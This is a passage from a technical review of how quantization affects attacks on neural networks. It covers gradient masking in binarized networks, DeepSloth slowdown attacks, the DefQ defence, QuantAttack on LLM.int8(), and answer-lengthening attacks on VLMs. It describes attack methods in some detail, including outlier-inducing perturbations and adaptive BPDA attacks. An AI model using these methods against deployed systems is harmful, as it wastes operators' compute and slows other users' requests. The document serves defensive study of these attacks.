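| Full | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
| 3 bits | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| 2 bits | 84.9% | 8.5% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| 1 bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

The 5-bit row is the clearest evidence that ordinary rounding lowers robustness, because the clean accuracies are almost equal. At 1 bit, the ordinary model also fails on most clean images, so its poor result under attack has more than one cause.

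With DQ, rounding no longer does harm, but it helps only a little. The penalty alone raises the full-precision model's accuracy under attack by 9.8 points, and rounding adds another 0.7 to 2.7 points. At the weakest penalty tested, $\beta = 0.0003$, however, rounding to 2 to 5 bits still lowered accuracy slightly, from 41.8% to between 39.3% and 41.1%, and only 1-bit rounding raised it, to 43.2%.

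FGSM is a weak attack. Lin and colleagues also used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps from a random starting point within the allowed range. For black-box attacks, they computed adversarial images on a separately trained VGG-16 and gave them to the defended model. In these tests, DQ used 1-bit activations and $\beta = 0.002$. They also added SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, which they tested only at this bit width. "Adversarial training" in the table means training on FGSM images computed after an initial random step. All attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels.

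| Dataset and training | FGSM, white-box | PGD, white-box | FGSM, black-box | PGD, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal | 39% | 1% | 63% | 64% |
| CIFAR-10, normal + DQ | 53% | 4% | 59% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 52% | 43% | 89% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial + DQ | 63% | 50% | 91% | 92% |
| SVHN, normal | 42% | 5% | 62% | 58% |
| SVHN, normal + DQ | 45% | 10% | 63% | 60% |
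| SVHN, adversarial | 53% | 30% | 74% | 83% |
| SVHN, adversarial + DQ | 59% | 47% | 80% | 89% |

Without adversarial training, DQ gives almost no protection against PGD. With adversarial training, it adds 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on SVHN. These tests do not show how much of the gain comes from rounding, because the 1-bit model also has the penalty and the full-precision model it is compared with does not.

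Lin and colleagues write that DQ consistently improves black-box robustness and shows no sign of gradient masking. Their results for normal training on CIFAR-10 contradict the first claim, since accuracy against black-box PGD fell from 64% to 50% with DQ. When the attacker could use 16 brightness steps, the DQ model was also slightly less accurate on FGSM images computed on the other model (40%) than on those computed on the DQ model itself (42%). This small difference hints at gradient masking, so FGSM probably overstates what DQ achieves on its own.

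### Rounding only the weights

Lin and colleagues concentrated on activations because the perturbation passes through them. In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019), Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre trained some networks with only the weights rounded and others with both weights and activations rounded, at 1 to 4 bits. Besides FGSM and Carlini–Wagner, they used two attacks that need no gradient from the model, SPSA and ZOO, which estimate one by changing the input slightly and comparing the outputs. The table gives accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images.

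| Attack | Full precision | Weights only, 1–4 bits | Weights and activations, 2–4 bits | Weights and activations, 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% | 11–19% | 17–19% | 66% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3% | 5–6% | 5–9% | 11% |
| SPSA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 73–83% | 56% |

Rounding the weights made almost no difference, even at 1 bit. Rounding the activations to 2–4 bits did not lower accuracy under FGSM either, so the large drop that Lin and colleagues found does not occur in every network. However, the full-precision network of Bernhard and colleagues started with only 12% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 39% for the Wide ResNet, so it had less to lose. Under stronger attacks, undefended models fail on nearly every image at any precision, so rounding can barely lower their accuracy further.

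The weight-only result follows from a simple decomposition in Song, Fallon and Li (2020), *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*. Let $\Delta W$ be the error from rounding the weights and $\Delta x$ the perturbation as it reaches a layer. The layer's output then changes by

$$(W + \Delta W)(x + \Delta x) - Wx = W\Delta x + \Delta W x + \Delta W \Delta x$$

The first term is the effect of the attack on the original model. The second is the rounding error, which is present for clean images too. The third is a product of two small quantities, and Song and colleagues ignore it. For a single weight of 0.234 rounded to 0.2, an input of 1 and a perturbation of 0.03, the three terms are 0.0070, −0.034 and −0.0010. Rounding changes the output, but the perturbation still shifts it by 0.006, compared with 0.007 before rounding.

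Rounding weights too coarsely can still ruin a model, and adversarially trained models may be especially sensitive to it. In *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, Song, Ranjan and Li (2021) started with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model that had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 46.8% under white-box PGD. Rounding all its weights to 3 bits with evenly spaced levels reduced these figures to 19.8% and 17.7%. They count this as a loss of robustness, but the rounded model already misclassified most clean images, and the attack lowered its accuracy by only about 2 more points.

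Their remedy is to choose the precision of each layer separately. The algorithm starts each layer at 1 bit and adds bits until the Lipschitz constants of the rounded weights and of the error $\Delta W$ fall below set thresholds. It tries both evenly spaced levels and logarithmic ones, which are denser near zero, and keeps the better option. For CIFAR-10 it chose logarithmic levels throughout, with 2 to 4 bits per layer. The resulting model reached 81.8% accuracy on clean images and 48.6% under white-box PGD. The rounding preserved the protection that adversarial training gave, but added at most a couple of points under this attack. Like Lin and colleagues' method, this one uses the Lipschitz constant to limit how much the attacker's change grows, but it also uses the constant to limit the error from rounding.

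The 2020 paper instead retrains the model to move its decision boundaries further from the training images. It also applies a nonlinear mapping to the weights of some layers, a step that Song, Fallon and Li describe as gradient masking. High accuracy against a white-box attack would therefore be weak evidence that the mapping makes the model more robust.

### Binarized networks and masked gradients

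The most encouraging early results came from binarized networks, whose weights and activations are almost all either −1 or +1. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) used FGSM to attack networks trained on MNIST, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under attack, the largest full-precision network had 17% accuracy, while the binarized network of the same size had 78%.

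Under black-box attack, however, the binarized network did worse. Galloway and colleagues trained a substitute network on the target's predictions and used it to compute FGSM images, which they then gave to the target. The full-precision network kept 73% accuracy, but the binarized one kept only 39%. The binarized network was therefore damaged much more by images computed on a different network than by images computed on itself, which is a typical symptom of masked gradients.

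Galloway and colleagues traced part of the masking to the size of the network's outputs. Weights of ±1 are large for a neural network, and they made the final scores about four times as large as usual. The softmax function, which converts these scores into probabilities, gives more extreme probabilities when the scores are larger. In a two-class model with a score difference of 5, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.007. With a difference of 20, four times as large, the probability is about 0.000000002. The gradient of the training loss shrinks in proportion, and errors in the computer's arithmetic can become larger than the gradient itself. When Galloway and colleagues added a small learned scaling factor inside the network, the binarized model's accuracy under the same FGSM attack fell from 78% to 16%, roughly that of the full-precision model.

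Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found vanishing gradients in quantized networks across several datasets and architectures. They rescaled the class scores when computing the attack, which restored the gradient without changing the predicted class. The attacks then succeeded on nearly every image, and Gupta and Ajanthan describe the earlier robustness as fake.

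Rounded activations also mask gradients in a way that scaling cannot repair, since they make the output change in jumps. This explains the odd ZOO results of Bernhard and colleagues. ZOO changes one pixel value by a small amount $h$ in each direction and estimates the slope as

$$\frac{g(x + h e_i) - g(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $g$ is the quantity the attack wants to change and $e_i$ selects the pixel value. If no activation crosses a threshold, the two outputs are equal and the estimated slope is zero. If one does cross, the slope can be enormous. ZOO therefore failed on 73–83% of images with activations at 2–4 bits, while SPSA, which copes better with noisy estimates, succeeded on all of them. Anyone who had tested only ZOO would have concluded that low-precision activations were an excellent defence. ZOO had no such trouble with weight-only rounding, because the output still varies smoothly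 with the input.

The effect of rounding also depends on the activation function. Lin and colleagues reproduced a 2018 defence by Adnan Siraj Rakin and others that combines adversarial training with activations rounded after a tanh function. At 2 bits, accuracy under white-box PGD was 71%, compared with 51% for a full-precision model with the same training. Against adversarial images made using another model, the tanh version's accuracy fell to 62%, while the full-precision model's rose to 66%. With ReLU6 in place of tanh, rounding showed no sign of gradient masking and brought no improvement.

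Galloway and colleagues also tried choosing the weights of one layer at random each time the network runs. Under 100 steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, the smallest such network kept 71% accuracy, compared with 7% for a binarized network with fixed weights and zero for almost all full-precision networks. After 1,000 steps, it kept 38%. Those weights changed at every step of the attack, so part of this protection probably comes from changing gradients. Averaging the gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did, would be a more demanding test.

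Binarized networks may keep a small real advantage in some settings. In tests by Bernhard and colleagues, the 1-bit network kept 16% accuracy under SPSA, while the full-precision network kept none. But its accuracy on clean images was 79%, compared with 89% for the full-precision network, a large loss for that much protection. Galloway and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy against black-box images between binarized and full-precision networks that had strong adversarial training on MNIST (96.4% and 96.7%).

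Researchers still interpret this literature differently. *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark for binarized networks, cites both a study that found these networks resilient and Gupta and Ajanthan's finding that their robustness is fake. It also reports that Lin and colleagues found quantized models especially vulnerable above 3 bits, but the table in Lin and colleagues' paper shows the largest losses at 3 bits and below.

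### Attacks computed on a different precision

If an operator runs a rounded copy of a public model, an attacker can compute adversarial images on the full-precision original and hope that they also work on the copy. Bernhard and colleagues found that FGSM, BIM and SPSA images transferred poorly between networks of different precision. They suggest two reasons. Rounding can map the clean and attacked values to the same level, which removes the attack's intended effect. The gradients of the two networks may also point in unrelated directions. The cosine similarity between the gradients, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, was close to 0.

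Precision may not be the only cause, because Bernhard and colleagues trained each network separately, and separately trained networks can differ even at the same precision. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) took images that two networks both classified correctly, attacked one network and counted the share of successful attacks that also worked on the other. Between full-precision ResNet18 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 90% of PGD images for CIFAR-10 transferred. For the Carlini–Wagner attack in its usual minimal-perturbation form, the figure was 4%. The transfer rate rose to 83% when they made the attack aim for a confident wrong answer, but the perturbation was then more than five times as large in the $L_2$ norm.

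Minimal Carlini–Wagner images hardly transfer even between full-precision models, so their poor transfer to a rounded model is weak evidence that rounding reduces transfer. PGD images are a better test. Ravikumar and colleagues found that the effect of rounding weights or activations on transfer depended so much on the dataset and architecture that they could give no general advice. Rounding the input to 1 or 2 bits reduced transfer more reliably.

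*David and Goliath* (2024) reports similarly mixed results for small devices that run models with 8-bit and 16-bit integers. How well attacks transferred from the full-precision model depended heavily on the combination of attack and model. On two of the three datasets, the cosine similarity between the gradients of the full-precision and integer models was 0. This is surprising at 16 bits, which allow 65,536 levels, so some difference other than rounding may have contributed.

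Many operators of VLMs would probably be more exposed than these experiments suggest. If an operator takes the same trained model the attacker has and quantizes its weights, each parameter changes only slightly, so the copy should resemble the original more closely than a separately trained network does. Attacks are therefore likely to transfer better, at least at moderate precision. This is an inference, because the experiments measured wrong labels from image classifiers, mostly small convolutional ones, and not the length of a large transformer's answers.

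Bernhard and colleagues tried to turn poor transfer into a defence by running a full-precision model together with four fully quantized ones, at 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. On CIFAR-10, the system answers only if at least four of the five models agree, which they did for 87% of clean images. The system rejected or correctly classified 60% of the Carlini–Wagner adversarial images and 44% of the BIM ones computed on the full-precision model. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the target device implements the model. It also runs five models for every request, so using it to protect a VLM from efficiency attacks would itself substantially increase the computation per request.

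## Quantization reported to stop a slowdown attack: DefQ

The classifiers in the experiments above do the same amount of work on every image, so an attacker can only make them give wrong answers. Other classifiers save computation by stopping early on easy images, and an attacker can slow these down. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reported in *DefQ* that quantizing the input image defeats an attack of this kind. This is the main positive result for quantization against an efficiency attack. DefQ rounds a frequency representation of the image and does not change the network. Its name is short for "Defensive Quantization", but it is unrelated to the method of that name by Lin and colleagues.

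### Networks that stop early

A multi-exit network has small classifiers, called exits, attached to its intermediate layers. Each exit in turn computes a probability for every class. If the highest probability meets a confidence threshold, the network returns that exit's answer and skips the remaining layers. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, the network stops at an exit that gives its top class a probability of 0.95, but continues past one that gives it 0.6. If no exit meets the threshold, the network returns the final classifier's answer, regardless of its confidence.

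Lower thresholds save more computation but cause more mistakes. Qiu and colleagues chose thresholds that reduced accuracy by at most 5% or 10% relative to the network's best. Early exits are especially useful when a small device runs the first layers and a remote server runs the rest, because an image that exits on the device doesn't have to be sent to the server.

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, use a score called efficacy to measure how much computation is saved. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of images finished against the share of the full computation used. This area is roughly one minus the average fraction of the full computation used per image. An efficacy of 0.78 therefore means that the average image uses about 22% of the full computation, and an efficacy of 0 means that every image uses all of it.

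### The DeepSloth attack

Ordinary adversarial images do not reliably slow these networks. When Hong and colleagues used a version of PGD that targets all exits, the accuracy of a multi-exit VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 fell from 89% to 10%, but its efficacy rose from 0.77 to 0.85. The exits made wrong predictions with high confidence, so the network stopped even earlier.

Their own attack, DeepSloth, makes the exits unsure. It looks for a perturbation $v$ that brings every exit close to equal probabilities for all classes:

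$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}\left(F_i(x+v),\, \bar{y}\right), \qquad \bar{y}_j = \frac{1}{m}$$

Here $F_i$ is the output of exit $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $m$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, the target is a probability of 0.1 for each class, far below any useful threshold. The limit $\epsilon$ is 0.03, or about 8 brightness steps.

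DeepSloth reduced the efficacy of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 from 0.77 to 0.01, and that of MSDNet, a network designed for early exits, from 0.89 to 0.06. Accuracy also collapsed, but the slowdown does not depend on that, since a variant that slightly favours the correct class left VGG-16 with 81% accuracy and an efficacy of 0.02. The attack is much less effective when the attacker has no access to the target network. Images computed on MSDNet lowered VGG-16's efficacy only to 0.63.

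Hong and colleagues also split an MSDNet between a device and a server. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the average latency from 0.5 ms to about 11 ms, a factor of 22. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, that Hong and colleagues' headline figure of 1.5–5× compares the added delay with the roughly 2 ms that the attacker spends on each image.

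### How DefQ rounds an image

DefQ uses the same steps as JPEG compression. It cuts each colour channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the 64 pixel values of a block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, ranging from the average brightness of the block to patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel. Quantization then rounds each coefficient $F(u,v)$ to a multiple of its own step size $Q(u,v)$. The usual JPEG rule is

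$$\tilde{F}(u,v) = Q(u,v) \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{F(u,v)}{Q(u,v)}\right)$$

and the inverse transform turns the rounded coefficients back into pixels. Many cameras already compress images this way, so Qiu and colleagues expect the defence to add no computation.

They derive the 64 step sizes from examples of the attack. For each block of a clean image and its DeepSloth version, they calculate

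$$r(u,v) = \frac{|F_{\text{clean}}(u,v)| + 1}{|F_{\text{attacked}}(u,v)| + 1}$$

They average these ratios over all blocks and images, then rescale the 64 averages to lie between 20 and 60. Low frequencies changed little, while some middle frequencies changed most.

As printed, the ratio would give the smallest steps, and so the finest rounding, to frequencies that the attack consistently strengthens, which is the opposite of what a defender would want. If the attack raises a coefficient from 4 to 9, the ratio is 0.5, and if it lowers one from 9 to 4, the ratio is 2. Qiu and colleagues do not discuss this, and they did not compare their table with a standard JPEG table or with equal steps for all frequencies. Stretching the range to 20–80 or 20–100 hardly changed their results, so the benefit may come from coarse rounding of frequencies in general rather than from the pattern they learned.

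### Why frequencies round differently from pixels

Rounding pixel values mostly preserves the attacker's average shift, because pixel values in photographs lie anywhere between two levels. But most high-frequency DCT coefficients in a photograph are close to 0, the middle of a rounding interval, so rounding removes small changes to them.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that DeepSloth's changes are often small enough for rounding to remove. Suppose the attack changes every pixel in a block by the full 7.65 brightness steps and the change spreads evenly over the 64 coefficients. JPEG scales the transform so that it preserves the $L_2$ norm, so each coefficient also changes by 7.65. At a step size of 20, a coefficient of 0 must change by at least 10 to round to another value, so rounding removes the change. The same change would not be removed from a coefficient that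 started at 8, if it pushed the coefficient up.

An attacker could cross the rounding thresholds within the same perturbation limit by matching the signs of the pixel changes to a single wave pattern. The same 7.65 steps per pixel can then move that pattern's coefficient by at least 50, while a coefficient of 0 only has to move by 30 at the coarsest step size of 60. But an attacker using DeepSloth would have no reason to concentrate the changes in this way without knowing about the rounding.

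### Results with and without DefQ

Qiu and colleagues tested multi-exit versions of VGG-16 and MobileNet (14 exits each) and ResNet-56 (27 exits). They attacked 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10. The attacker knew everything about the network but nothing about DefQ. The table gives results for the stricter thresholds (at most 5% relative loss of accuracy) and the attack that limits the largest change to any pixel. The researchers assume that the device holds the first three exits, so "Finished by exit 3" is the share of images that would never leave the device.

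| Network | Measure | Clean | Clean + DefQ | Attacked | Attacked + DefQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Finished by exit 3 | 55% | 54% | 0% | 26% |
| VGG-16 | Efficacy | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| VGG-16 | Accuracy | 84% | 82% | 13% | 72% |
| ResNet-56 | Finished by exit 3 | 20% | 21% | 0% | 7% |
| ResNet-56 | Efficacy | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-56 | Accuracy | 80% | 77% | 21% | 69% |
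| MobileNet | Finished by exit 3 | 53% | 57% | 0% | 27% |
| MobileNet | Efficacy | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| MobileNet | Accuracy | 78% | 76% | 21% | 67% |

DefQ does little harm to performance on clean images, lowering accuracy by 2 to 3 points and barely reducing efficacy. It helps a lot against the attack, but "defeat", the word Qiu and colleagues use, is too strong. If efficacy is one minus the average share of the full computation used, an attacked image on VGG-16 uses about 98% of the full computation without DefQ and 47% with it, compared with 22% for a clean image. DefQ therefore removes about two-thirds of the added computation on VGG-16, and almost four-fifths on ResNet-56, but an attacked image on VGG-16 still uses more than twice as much computation as a clean one.

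The device keeps fewer images than these figures might suggest. On VGG-16, it sends 45% of clean images to the server. Under attack it sends every image, and DefQ lowers that only to 74%. Gu and colleagues say in their survey that DefQ restores early exits to over 85% on all three networks. In the original paper, that figure is for VGG-16 alone and counts images that finish by the tenth of 14 exits, long after they have left the device.

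The step sizes came from one type of perturbation but also helped against others. For DeepSloth images with perturbations bounded in $L_2$ norm, efficacy on VGG-16 rose from 0.42 to 0.66. Qiu and colleagues left measurements of time and energy on real devices for future work.

### No test against an attacker who knows

DefQ scored better against DeepSloth than the adversarial training Hong and colleagues had tried, but it was tested on an attack that didn't take the defence into account. Hong and colleagues' VGG-16, trained on DeepSloth images, had an accuracy of only 72% on clean images. Under attack it kept an efficacy of 0.44 and 67% accuracy, compared with 0.53 and 72% for DefQ. Hong and colleagues computed the attack on the trained network itself, while Qiu and colleagues computed theirs on a network without DefQ.

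Qiu and colleagues argue that knowing about the defence would not help an attacker, because the rounding step has no usable gradient. This is gradient masking, and BPDA gets around it. They mention BPDA, but say only that they believe more advanced gradient obfuscation, from another paper by Han Qiu, could stop it. The obfuscation methods described earlier depend on making the processed image very different from the original. DefQ's output, like that of plain rounding, stays close to its input, so BPDA would probably work against it. Räber and colleagues used an adaptive attack to reduce accuracy under a JPEG defence to almost zero, and DefQ differs from JPEG mainly in its step sizes.

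An attacker could also aim at fewer exits. The DeepSloth loss covers every exit, but the perturbation only has to get an image past the first three to send it to the server. *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game* warns that attacking a fixed set of exits can make a defence look stronger than it is.

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an adaptive test of DefQ. They attacked a system in which a small classifier on a device answers if the gap between its two highest class probabilities is large enough, and otherwise sends the image to a bigger model on a server. Perturbations of up to 8 brightness steps raised the share of CIFAR-100 images sent to the server from 46.3% to 99.9%. They then tested twelve preprocessing defences that need no training, including JPEG and bit-depth reduction. Adaptive attacks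 using BPDA and averaging over random transformations defeated all twelve, sending at least 99.8% of images to the server.

The survey, which has the same lead author, presents this result as contradicting the conjecture in *DefQ*. The result is strong indirect evidence, but the defences listed in the survey do not include DefQ or the advanced obfuscation that Qiu and colleagues had in mind. The system also makes one confidence decision per image, whereas DeepSloth has to keep confidence low at many exits. No work cited here has run an adaptive attack on DefQ.

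Evidence from other slowdown attacks is mixed. The survey describes a test by Monteuuis and others of JPEG compression against four attacks that flood an object detector with false detections. Compression brought the number of detections close to normal for three of the four attacks on one model, but was less consistent on other models. The test counted detections instead of measuring time, and the attacker did not adapt to the compression. According to the survey, input quantization does not stop another attack, which raises energy use by reducing the number of zero activations.

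### Stopping once and stopping at every token

Even if DefQ's results held up against adaptive attacks, they might not carry over to a VLM, which needs a more reliable defence. The worst an attacker can do to a multi-exit network is make it run all its layers once, but an attack can increase a VLM's computation much more. As an illustration, suppose a defence works perfectly on 90% of attacked images and fails completely on the other 10%. A multi-exit network that normally uses half of its full computation would use 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 of it on average, an increase of 10%. A VLM that normally writes 50 tokens and has a limit of 1,024 would write 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,024 ≈ 147 tokens on average, almost three times as many.

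The decisions also depend on one another differently. A multi-exit network makes at most a few dozen decisions about the same image, and the answer computed at one exit does not feed into the next. In a VLM, each stopping decision depends on the tokens already written. If $p_t$ is the probability of ending the answer at step $t$, given that the model has not yet stopped, then

$$\Pr(\text{more than } n \text{ tokens}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - p_t)$$

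If $p_t$ were a constant $p$, answers with no length limit would average $1/p$ tokens, and partly restoring $p$ would work fairly well. Suppose an attack lowers $p$ from 2% to 0.5%, which lengthens the average answer from 50 tokens to 200. A defence that raises $p$ to only 1% would shorten it to 100, removing two-thirds of the added tokens.

In a real VLM, however, $p_t$ varies with the text so far, and a rambling start may keep it low even if the image no longer has much influence. Rounding the image does not change the words the model has already written. Experiments on multi-exit networks cannot show how often a rambling start has this effect.

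VLMs also receive larger and more varied images than those in CIFAR-10. Coarse frequency rounding that barely affects whether a model recognizes a truck could blur small print in a screenshot, and so change the length of the answer to a clean image. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, no one has tested whether any of the input transformations it reviews, including DefQ, would work against images designed to make VLMs write long answers.

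## Low-precision inference as the target: QuantAttack

Attackers can use quantized inference itself to waste computation. In one popular 8-bit scheme, the image's content affects how much of the arithmetic runs at low precision. Amit Baras, Alon Zolfi and colleagues exploited this in *QuantAttack* by computing images that make each pass through the network use more resources.

### How LLM.int8() splits a multiplication

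A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, spends much of its time multiplying a matrix of activations by a matrix of weights. Each row of the activation matrix belongs to one token or image patch, and each column to one feature. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022) found that a few columns in large language models contain values up to 20 times as large as the others. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, about 150,000 of these outliers appeared in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in six columns. Removing those columns made the model's text predictions far worse, while removing the same number of random columns made almost no difference.

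Such outliers would widen the gap between levels for all the other values, so LLM.int8() multiplies every column that contains a value with magnitude above 6 separately, in 16 bits. It rounds the remaining columns to 8 bits, multiplies them as integers, converts the result back and adds it to the 16-bit result. In the language models that Dettmers and colleagues tested, more than 99.9% of the values stayed in 8 bits.

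Take two patches with four features each, and one column of weights:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1.2 & 8.0 & 0.9 \\ 1.0 & 0.4 & 0.3 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 1.0 \\ -0.5 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The third column contains 8.0, so it takes the 16-bit path and contributes 8.0 × (−0.5) = −4 to the first patch's result. The first patch's other values have a maximum size of 1.2. Multiplying them by 127/1.2 and rounding gives 53, −127 and 95. The other weights, multiplied by 127 and rounded, become 76, 127 and 25. The integer calculation is

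$$53 \cdot 76 - 127 \cdot 127 + 95 \cdot 25 = -9{,}726$$

and dividing by the two scales gives −0.724, close to the exact −0.72. The total is −4.724 instead of −4.72.

The small 0.3 in the second row also takes the 16-bit path because LLM.int8() moves whole columns. If an attacker raises the 1.0 in the second row to 7, the first column moves too, and half of the multiplications then run at 16 bits. One large value in every column would make all of them run at 16 bits.

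### Images that create outliers

Baras and colleagues assume a white-box attacker and use a version of PGD. For each column of each quantized layer's input, the attack takes the four largest values and pushes any that are below the threshold towards a target of 70. With $h$ columns, $K = 4$ and threshold $\tau = 6$, the attack tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{quant}} = \sum_{\text{layers}} \frac{1}{Kh} \sum_{\substack{x \in \text{top-}K \\ |x| < \tau}} \left(|x| - 70\right)^2$$

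A second term keeps the class scores close to their original values, so that monitoring the predictions does not reveal the attack. No pixel value may change by more than 16 brightness steps.

The main targets were ViT and DeiT, two transformers that classify images. Baras and colleagues also attacked four other models without the term that preserves the output. The table compares attacked inputs with clean ones. "Outliers" is the paper's count of matrix multiplications done at 16 bits.

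| Model | Task | Outliers | Memory | Energy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Image classification | ×16.8 | +17.2% | +6.9% | +8.8% |
| DeiT | Image classification | ×5.3 | +29.1% | +5.5% | +9.0% |
| OWLv2 | Object detection from text | ×2.3 | +3.1% | +2.7% | +4.9% |
| YOLOS | Object detection | ×6.9 | +1.0% | +9.3% | +3.4% |
| GIT | Image captioning | ×1.5 | +2.3% | +2.3% | +0.2% |
| Whisper | Speech recognition | ×1.7 | +2.2% | +2.9% | +1.4% |

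About 90% of the attacked images kept their original label on ViT and DeiT. Random noise and ordinary PGD changed time and energy by less than 3% on these models, so the increases come from targeting the outliers, not from perturbing the image in general.

The increases in memory use, time and energy are small considering how many outliers the attack creates. On ViT, it produced them only in the last three of the model's 12 blocks, because the normalization layers in earlier blocks shrink the values too much. The base version of ViT has about 83,000 columns across its quantized layers. If the paper's count refers to columns, about 4,000 of them, or 5%, go through the 16-bit path when the model processes an attacked image. When Baras and colleagues allowed perturbations that made the image look like noise, memory use rose by 70%, time by 25% and energy by 12%.

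An attacker also needs to know the model fairly well. Images computed on ViT raised DeiT's outlier count by only 11%, and images computed on DeiT raised ViT's by 10%. Images computed on the two models together worked on both, adding 7% to ViT's processing time and 7.5% to DeiT's.

On a shared server, one person's image can slow down other people's requests. LLM.int8() stacks the images in a batch into one matrix, so a large value from one image sends its whole column to the 16-bit path for every image in the batch. A single attacked image raised memory use by 11.7% in a batch of two, but by 3.5% in a batch of 16. Baras and colleagues suggest that larger batches already contain natural outliers in many columns, so the attacked image adds fewer new ones.

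GIT writes captions, which makes it the closest of these models to a current VLM. Its processing time barely changed, so the captions probably did not get much longer, though Baras and colleagues did not report their length. The effect may also be small because each decoding step after prefill usually multiplies only the newest token's activations. Outliers in the image tokens' activations then add no further work unless the text tokens' activations contain outliers too.

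Efficiency attacks that lengthen answers can do much more damage. A 7% increase on a 100-token answer uses as much energy as eight extra tokens, according to the energy figures Duan and colleagues fitted for Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Limiting the 16-bit path

Baras and colleagues tested a cap on the share of columns in each layer that may use 16 bits. If an image exceeds the cap, the defence keeps a random selection of the outlier columns and clips the large values in the others to below the threshold. With a 5% cap, the number of 16-bit columns for attacked images on ViT fell from about 4,000 to 503, roughly twice the clean level of 237. Accuracy on clean images was 80.86%, compared with 80.89% without the cap. A 1% cap reduced the number of 16-bit columns to 178 but lowered accuracy to 79.49%.

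Unlike rounding pixels, this defence limits the 16-bit work for every possible image, so an attacker who knows about it can reach the limit but not exceed it. It may still reduce accuracy under attack, because the random selection could keep the attacker's outliers and clip the natural ones that the model needs. The accuracy figures don't test this because they cover only clean images.

Operators can also choose a scheme that has no separate path for outliers. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) describes several that are common for language models. GPTQ and AWQ round only the weights. GPTQ chooses the rounded weights so that each layer's output changes as little as possible, while AWQ protects the weights that matter most. SmoothQuant rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits, after rescaling them so that the activations contain fewer extreme values.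 None of these schemes switches columns to 16 bits depending on the input, so QuantAttack's outliers cannot add work in this way. This is also true of PTQ4ViT and RepQ-ViT, two schemes for vision transformers that fix their settings in advance using sample images.

However, these fixed schemes can be more vulnerable to attacks that cause wrong answers. When Baras and colleagues dropped the term that preserves the label, accuracy fell to 10–11% under PTQ4ViT and RepQ-ViT, compared with 20–26% under LLM.int8(). They attribute the difference to the sample images, which do not prepare a fixed scheme for such extreme values, whereas LLM.int8() handles them at higher precision.

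### What low precision saves when answers get longer

If low precision reduces a VLM's cost per token, long answers become cheaper, but an attack that lengthens an answer still multiplies its cost by the same factor. Suppose an attack stretches an answer from 400 tokens to 900, and that cost is proportional to the number of generated tokens, an approximation that Xing and colleagues also use. At one unit per token, the clean answer costs 400 units and the attacked one 900. If low precision halves the cost per token, these fall to 200 and 450 units, so the attacked answer still costs 2.25 times as much as the clean one.

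The ratio stays the same whenever quantization reduces the fixed cost and the cost per token by the same factor $c$:

$$\frac{c\,E_{\text{fixed}} + c\,e\,L(x')}{c\,E_{\text{fixed}} + c\,e\,L(x)} = \frac{E_{\text{fixed}} + e\,L(x')}{E_{\text{fixed}} + e\,L(x)}$$

If quantization reduces only the resources used for output tokens, the ratio falls slightly. With a fixed overhead of 100 units, it is 1,000/500 = 2.0 at full precision and 550/300 ≈ 1.83 when each output token uses half the resources.

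The attack now adds 250 units per answer instead of 500. But an operator who uses this saving to run fewer machines has less spare capacity, so the attack overloads the remaining machines as easily as before.

Whether low precision halves inference time also depends on the scheme and the hardware. Lian and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.2 to 1.4 times for a common way of running 4-bit weights. At those speeds, the 900-token answer takes as long as 643 to 750 tokens would at full precision, well above the original 400.

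LLM.int8() saves memory more reliably than time. Dettmers and colleagues found that it ran 1.81 times as fast as 16-bit multiplication for one layer of a 175-billion-parameter model, but only 0.14 times as fast at the smallest size, with 768 features per token. The base versions of ViT and DeiT also have 768 features, so plain 16-bit inference might well be faster for them. It would also avoid QuantAttack, though it would use more memory.

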